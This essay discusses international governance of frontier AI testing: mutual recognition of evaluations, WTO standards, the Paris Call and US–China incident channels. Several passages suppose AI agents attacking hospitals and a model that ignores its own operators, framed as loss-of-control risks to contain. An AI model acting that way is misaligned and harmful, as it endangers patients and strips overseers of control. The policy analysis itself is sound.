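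Some AI laws allow for recognition. The EU's AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements, but that provision doesn't cover evaluations of frontier models. California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. This resembles the strongest form of recognition, but it applies only to incident reports within the United States.

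No known public agreement requires one country to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. A secret agreement could exist, particularly for tests that use classified information. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference was still calling for governments to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence would be comparable and open to review. Its contributors included Chinese and European institutions, so both sides have some interest in that goal.

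### Whether recognition would reward lax regulators

If a result from any member counts everywhere, a developer has a reason to go wherever a favorable result is easiest to get. One laboratory might find that Heron succeeds in 30% of attacks after five days of careful elicitation, while another finds 10% after an hour. If the threshold is 20%, only the second result falls below it, so the developer would prefer that laboratory. Laboratories that earn fees from developers might then compete to be less thorough.

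Something similar happened in the EU, where a medical device approved by one certifier could be sold across the whole European market. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a certifier willing to help them sell it. Even patients in countries with careful certifiers would have had no protection from an implant that a careless one approved elsewhere.

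How much a developer could gain by shopping for lenient treatment depends on what countries agree to accept from each other. If they accept only test data, the developer can look for an easy laboratory, but each government still applies its own threshold. If they accept certificates, the developer can also look for a lenient certifier. If they accept each other's rules as equivalent, the developer could also benefit from weak laws and weak enforcement. Faveri and colleagues see consistent rules as a way to reduce this shopping, which is plausible because developers gain less by moving when the rules are alike. Recognition without consistent rules could make the shopping worse.

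Minimum standards would prevent the crudest version of this problem. Members could refuse any cyber evaluation that fell below a minimum amount of expert time or a minimum token budget. They could also require every evaluation to be pre-registered, so that a developer couldn't try five laboratories and submit only the best score. But the minimum can become the usual amount of effort, and a laboratory can meet it and still do poor work.

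Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much stronger incentive. An international agency would certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced AI chips. A government that weakened its rules to attract developers would lose access to the hardware they need. Belfield admits that the case for such schemes would be much weaker if developers needed less computing power or could spread training across many sites. The countries that control the chips would also have to let an outside agency judge their own rules.

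Peer audits can detect poor work that meets the minimum on paper. After the scandal over the fake hip, the EU introduced joint inspections of certifiers by officials from the Commission and several countries. Audits of AI testing should also repeat some evaluations without warning, because a visiting team could miss weak elicitation in a well-organised laboratory. If a laboratory repeatedly scored the same models lower than its peers did, the other members could suspend recognition until it explained the difference. The OECD's ten-year interval would be far too long, and an annual audit would be more suitable.

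A safeguard clause protects a country while such a dispute continues. Canada could reject a foreign result immediately if it had evidence of a serious error, but it would have to give its reasons within, say, 30 days and arrange a new test. Without the deadline, a government could use the clause to favour domestic laboratories or delay a foreign competitor, a problem that also arises in trade law. Canada should be able to restrict Heron during those 30 days, because delaying a safe model usually does less harm than accepting one that can attack hospitals.

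## How a standard comes to apply worldwide

Recognition agreements and other treaties bind only the countries that join them, and no standards body can impose a test on every state. ISO, for example, is a private association whose standards are voluntary. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to an exception, because it can bind all UN members when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could in principle add duties concerning AI models that help people make such weapons, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

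Standards can spread without a world legislature. Shipping containers have the same dimensions almost everywhere because ports, ships and lorries all work better that way. A standard for testing AI could spread by several routes, though each would miss some countries or companies.

### National law and the WTO

A voluntary standard becomes compulsory when a national law refers to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, gives governments a reason to refer to the same standard. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members that regulate a product must base their rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government whose rule departs from the standard and could significantly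 affect trade must notify the other members and consider their comments. The EU notified the other members of its draft AI Act in 2021.

A dispute over tinned fish shows how much force WTO rules can give a voluntary standard. The EU let companies use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru sold a different species, and an international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for it. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body sided with Peru, and the EU changed its rule.

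In a later case about tuna, Mexico argued that a regional agreement's definition of "dolphin-safe" fishing was an international standard. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2012 because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Guidance from the national AI institutes in the ten-member International Network might not qualify for the same reason, unless every WTO member could join the network. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the proposed standard for testing text-generating systems, would have a better claim to being an international standard.

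The WTO agreement has large gaps for AI. It covers goods, so it probably applies to a model inside a car or a medical device. Access to a model over the internet is usually a service, and the WTO's rules on technical standards for services are much looser. The agreement limits how governments regulate but doesn't require them to regulate, so a country with no testing law doesn't breach it. Governments can also cite national security to justify stricter rules. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

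### Access to a large market

A large market can influence products sold beyond its borders, because selling one version everywhere is often cheaper than making a special version for that market. EU law has required new phones to have USB-C charging ports since December 2024, and Apple had already switched its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them only in Europe. Developers can easily make software behave differently in each country, or keep it out of a market. In 2024 Meta did not license the Llama 3.2 models that process images to developers based in the EU.

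Safety testing falls between the charging port and the app store, because versions with different filters can still share the same weights.

Christoph argues that EU requirements for evaluation, documentation and incident reporting will spread if meeting them is the cheapest way to show trustworthiness everywhere. Other parliaments wouldn't need to copy the AI Act. He wanted the AI Office to publish a structured summary for evaluations before enforcement began in August 2026, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could apply its own threshold without ordering another test. He also proposed an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

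An invented example helps to test this argument. Suppose the EU's package of evidence costs a developer €2 million, and a separate package for each of five other countries costs €800,000. If all five accept the EU package after €200,000 of changes each, the developer spends €3 million instead of €6 million. In general,

saving = k × (s − t)

where k is the number of other countries that both require evidence and accept the EU's version, s is the cost of a separate package, and t is the cost of adapting the EU's. If only two of the five accept it, the saving falls to €1.2 million. If none of the five requires any evidence, the saving is zero, and sending them the package anyway would cost the developer money.

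That premise is the weakest, because few governments outside the EU require evidence about frontier models, and no known agreement obliges any of them to accept a European report. Christoph expects his argument to apply best to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer a domestic system, even if it is expensive, because it builds local skill in evaluation.

The argument also depends on the EU's requirements being clear and cheap to follow. Christoph warns that if the AI Office accepts reports with no common structure, each jurisdiction will build its own template. This is a real possibility because the European standards are late.

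A third premise is that the EU's 450 million consumers are too large a market for developers to give up. This may be true, but developers don't always get to decide. The EU can set conditions for a model's sale, but it can't make the United States permit the sale. In June 2026, the United States issued an order against foreign access to two Anthropic models. The European AI Forum, an industry group, then complained in a press release, *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), that Europe relies on American providers, and demanded a summit on technological autonomy.

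Christoph's argument is therefore more convincing about the form of test evidence than about how safe a model must be. A developer might send the same well-organised report to twelve governments, eleven of which might have no law that lets them act on it.

### Government purchasing

A government can also set conditions as a customer. It can usually do this faster than it can pass a law, and companies that want the contract will comply.

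The software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, spread partly in this way. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, and used it to break into the networks of several federal agencies. A US executive order in May 2021 directed officials to define the minimum contents of a bill of materials and to work towards requiring one from the government's suppliers. The definition, published that July, named three existing file formats, one of which, SPDX, became an ISO/IEC standard the same year. The EU then included the idea in its Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials from December 2027.

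In January 2026 the White House withdrew its government-wide requirements on software security and left each agency to decide what to ask of suppliers. The practice survived because companies had already built tools for it and the EU had made it law.

Governments could similarly refuse to buy a frontier model that lacks an evidence record. If 20 governments used the same contract clause, a developer would have a strong reason to produce that record for every model. The clause wouldn't apply to a developer that doesn't sell to governments, or to a model that a company uses only internally. Anyone can also download an openly released model without a contract.

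### Trade and digital agreements

Trade agreements can include promises about AI rules. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020. South Korea joined in 2024, and China has applied. Members agree to "endeavour" to promote governance frameworks for trustworthy AI. That promise is hard to enforce, but such an agreement gives officials a regular forum in which to adopt something more specific, such as a common evidence record.

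These agreements can also hinder testing. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops governments from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. The agreement doesn't mention model weights, so a developer might argue that a routine demand for deep access to a model violates it. Negotiators could avoid this dispute in future agreements by adding one sentence that protects access for safety and security testing.

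### Promises by companies

A company can apply the same promise wherever it operates, without waiting for legislation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. They included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the promises covered companies from political blocs whose governments find it hard to reach agreements with each other. Four more companies signed later.

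METR had found published frameworks from only twelve companies by the end of 2025. A company can also rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Company promises are most useful when a law later makes them binding, as California's did with the duty to publish and follow a framework.

### Treaties and the United Nations

Aviation has one of the most successful treaty systems for technical standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states, and its council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't comply must report how its rules differ. The organisation audits national regulators but can't ground an unsafe airline. Countries can enforce the standards by restricting access to their markets. The United States, for example, stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short of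 the international standards.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, prefers a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors track nuclear material, which is hard to make and leaves physical traces. AI inspectors could look for large data centres, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives. Countries could also refuse to join an AI treaty or withdraw from it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

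The UN's existing work on AI can inform governments but can't bind them. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

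### The September call

On the day of that brief, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators
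- governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold

The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, and that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call.

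The call uses the word "mandatory", but only a national law can make testing mandatory, and most of the signatories' countries have no such law for frontier models. Those countries could pass one without waiting for the UN. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, made a similar criticism in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. He is right that enforcement needn't wait, but an agreement is still needed, because the EU's power to fine developers does little for Kenya when an AI agent damages a Kenyan clinic.

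### The Paris Call

France brought governments and companies together on 9 November to sign a longer declaration, the Paris Call. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains several commitments that would directly affect testing:

| Subject | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools | Who writes it, and by when |
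| Results | Publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers can stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | When they must do so |
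| Incidents | Closer agreement on how to classify incidents, and timely sharing of serious ones | Deadlines, and whether a new mechanism is needed |

The declaration also commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but developers have nothing to comply with where no such standard exists. The signatories name the International Network as a body that can make results more comparable, which could give the institutes' technical work more political support.

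Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting, so their governments may have signed later. Both copies list Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies. Only the Canadian copy lists the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups.

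The wording also differs. The Dutch copy lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian page described the statement as "being updated", which may explain the differences. But verification is the most demanding of the four areas, and a government could reasonably deny having agreed to it.

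The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. It adds that the text sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to the contents but that voluntary promises fail without regulators to follow them up.

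The shared repository would be the most useful early test of the Paris Call. If the signatories publish comparable results there within a year, outsiders will be able to see which companies kept their promise, but nobody can penalise the signatories if the repository stays empty.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an agreement between their governments would cover more of the danger than the Paris Call does. In September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, as *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported. They also created a regular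 dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for evaluating and testing models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, and to meet again in Miami in December.

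The night before the Shenzhen summit, the public still didn't know who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether the channel works depends on those details. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would need a person in Washington who could identify the developer and order it to stop the agent. They would also need to believe that the attack was an accident. A warning from Washington before the hospital noticed the attack would help convince them, because a deliberate attacker has little reason to report its own attack.

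### What each side wants

The Trump administration accepts voluntary testing and direct talks with China but opposes international control. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration argues that binding rules could slow American companies while competitors ignore the rules, and that a world body could give authoritarian governments influence over American technology. These concerns are reasonable, since a government that secretly broke a treaty could gain an advantage over one that obeyed it. But the American position leaves other countries dependent on American decisions about models that can also affect their hospitals.

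China wants the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies, which is largely a criticism of American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The plan China published with the proposal supports risk testing, sharing information about threats and helping poorer countries. China's approach appeals to governments outside the smaller Western groups. It would also give China more influence over the rules, and American officials are unlikely to let a Shanghai-based body examine American developers' models.

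The EU already has binding rules and would benefit if other jurisdictions used compatible ones, because its developers would face fewer separate requirements abroad and its regulators could learn from foreign tests. The Commission's president signed the September call, but Al Bayan reports that no official EU representative took part in the Paris meeting.

Other countries mostly want access to AI, warnings about its risks and a say in the rules. Britain plans to promote international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026). In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on evaluation but stressed that countries could supervise models differently. Kenya and South Africa signed a September call that links safety to sharing the benefits of AI. These countries would have little reason to adopt a standard that restricted models and offered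 them nothing in return.

These positions can shift. In February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive AI at an earlier Paris summit. Britain and the United States refused, and Britain said the text did too little about national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025). The narrower declaration of November 2026 dealt much more with security, and the Dutch list includes Britain but not China.

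### A narrow core

GCSP argues that governments could agree on extreme risks even while they compete in other areas. Its article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and lists four shared concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It proposes extra scrutiny for models that use at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and are much more capable than earlier models. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

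Manipulation doesn't belong in the first agreement. The American and Chinese governments disagree about which political messages are harmful, so they would disagree about what to test. The compute band is also doubtful, because a model as capable as Mythos may fall below it. The remaining three dangers offer more hope, for different reasons:

| Danger | Why governments might agree | Main obstacle | A realistic first step |
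|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Treaties already ban these weapons, and Resolution 1540 covers non-state groups | Test questions can reveal dangerous knowledge | Each country tests its own models and confirms that it has done so |
| Cyberattacks | Every country has hospitals and banks to protect | Governments want these abilities for their own spies and armed forces | Warnings about attacks by uncontrolled agents |
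| Loss of control | No government wants a model that ignores its own operators | Evaluators lack settled tests | Shared rules for containing agents during tests |

Containment may be the easiest place to start. An American laboratory that learned how to keep agents inside a test would lose little by sharing the method with a Chinese one, and it would gain some protection from Chinese accidents. Containment methods also reveal much less than a cyber test does about what a model can do. The American and Chinese governments have already reached one narrow agreement on AI, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

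Even a narrow agreement needs a way to detect cheating or careless testing. The parties could exchange methods and a few harmless practice tasks, then compare scores on openly released models. This would show whether each side's testers were competent without giving anyone access to a secret model. The comparison wouldn't reveal a hidden, untested model, so the agreement would reduce accidents more reliably than it would prevent deliberate violations.

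A shared core that covers only testing and warnings therefore looks achievable. Common limits on what models may do look much less likely, because the United States hasn't shared its classified cyber scale and China would have little reason to accept a limit it couldn't read.

### Objections to a worldwide standard

A worldwide standard could end up as weak as its least willing member wants. The Paris Call's loose wording on outside testing is some evidence of this risk. Aviation avoids it by treating the international standard as a minimum, but under WTO rules a country that demands more than an international standard may have to justify doing so. A testing standard could address this problem by expressly letting governments set their own thresholds, so that a strict threshold would be consistent with the standard.

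Large companies could also shape a standard to suit themselves. Committee work takes years, and a company such as Microsoft can pay several engineers to do it, while a small developer can't spare one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies should still be allowed to help write test methods, because they know how their models fail, but they should have to declare their interests and take no part in decisions about thresholds.

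Governments can capture a standard too. An ISO/IEC standard from 2005 included a random-number generator promoted by the US National Security Agency, and researchers later found that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew its support for the generator in 2014. When the agency proposed two new encryption methods for another ISO/IEC standard, experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected, and the committee dropped them in 2018. Having sceptical members from many countries is a practical defence against capture, which is one reason to want both American and Chinese experts on the committee that writes AI tests.

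A standard can be a disguised trade barrier. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption standard, which foreign manufacturers could obtain only by working with selected Chinese companies. The United States objected, and China suspended the rule in 2004. A country could do the same with AI by requiring a test that only its own laboratories may run. WTO members have duties to notify each other of their rules and to use international standards, which help to expose such requirements, at least for goods. For online models, governments would need to write similar duties into digital agreements and let any competent laboratory apply to run the test.

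Poorer countries and civil society are often absent when experts write standards. Each national body has one vote at ISO, but a vote is of little use to a country that can't afford to send an expert. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network. Even reading a standard can be expensive, because ISO sells most of them. Since 2003, a trust fund in the international food-standards system has paid to build the expertise poorer countries need to take part. A levy on frontier developers could support a similar fund for AI that also helps civil-society experts participate. Wider participation will slow some decisions, so a committee could issue urgent test methods for a fixed period and let the full membership revise them before they become permanent.
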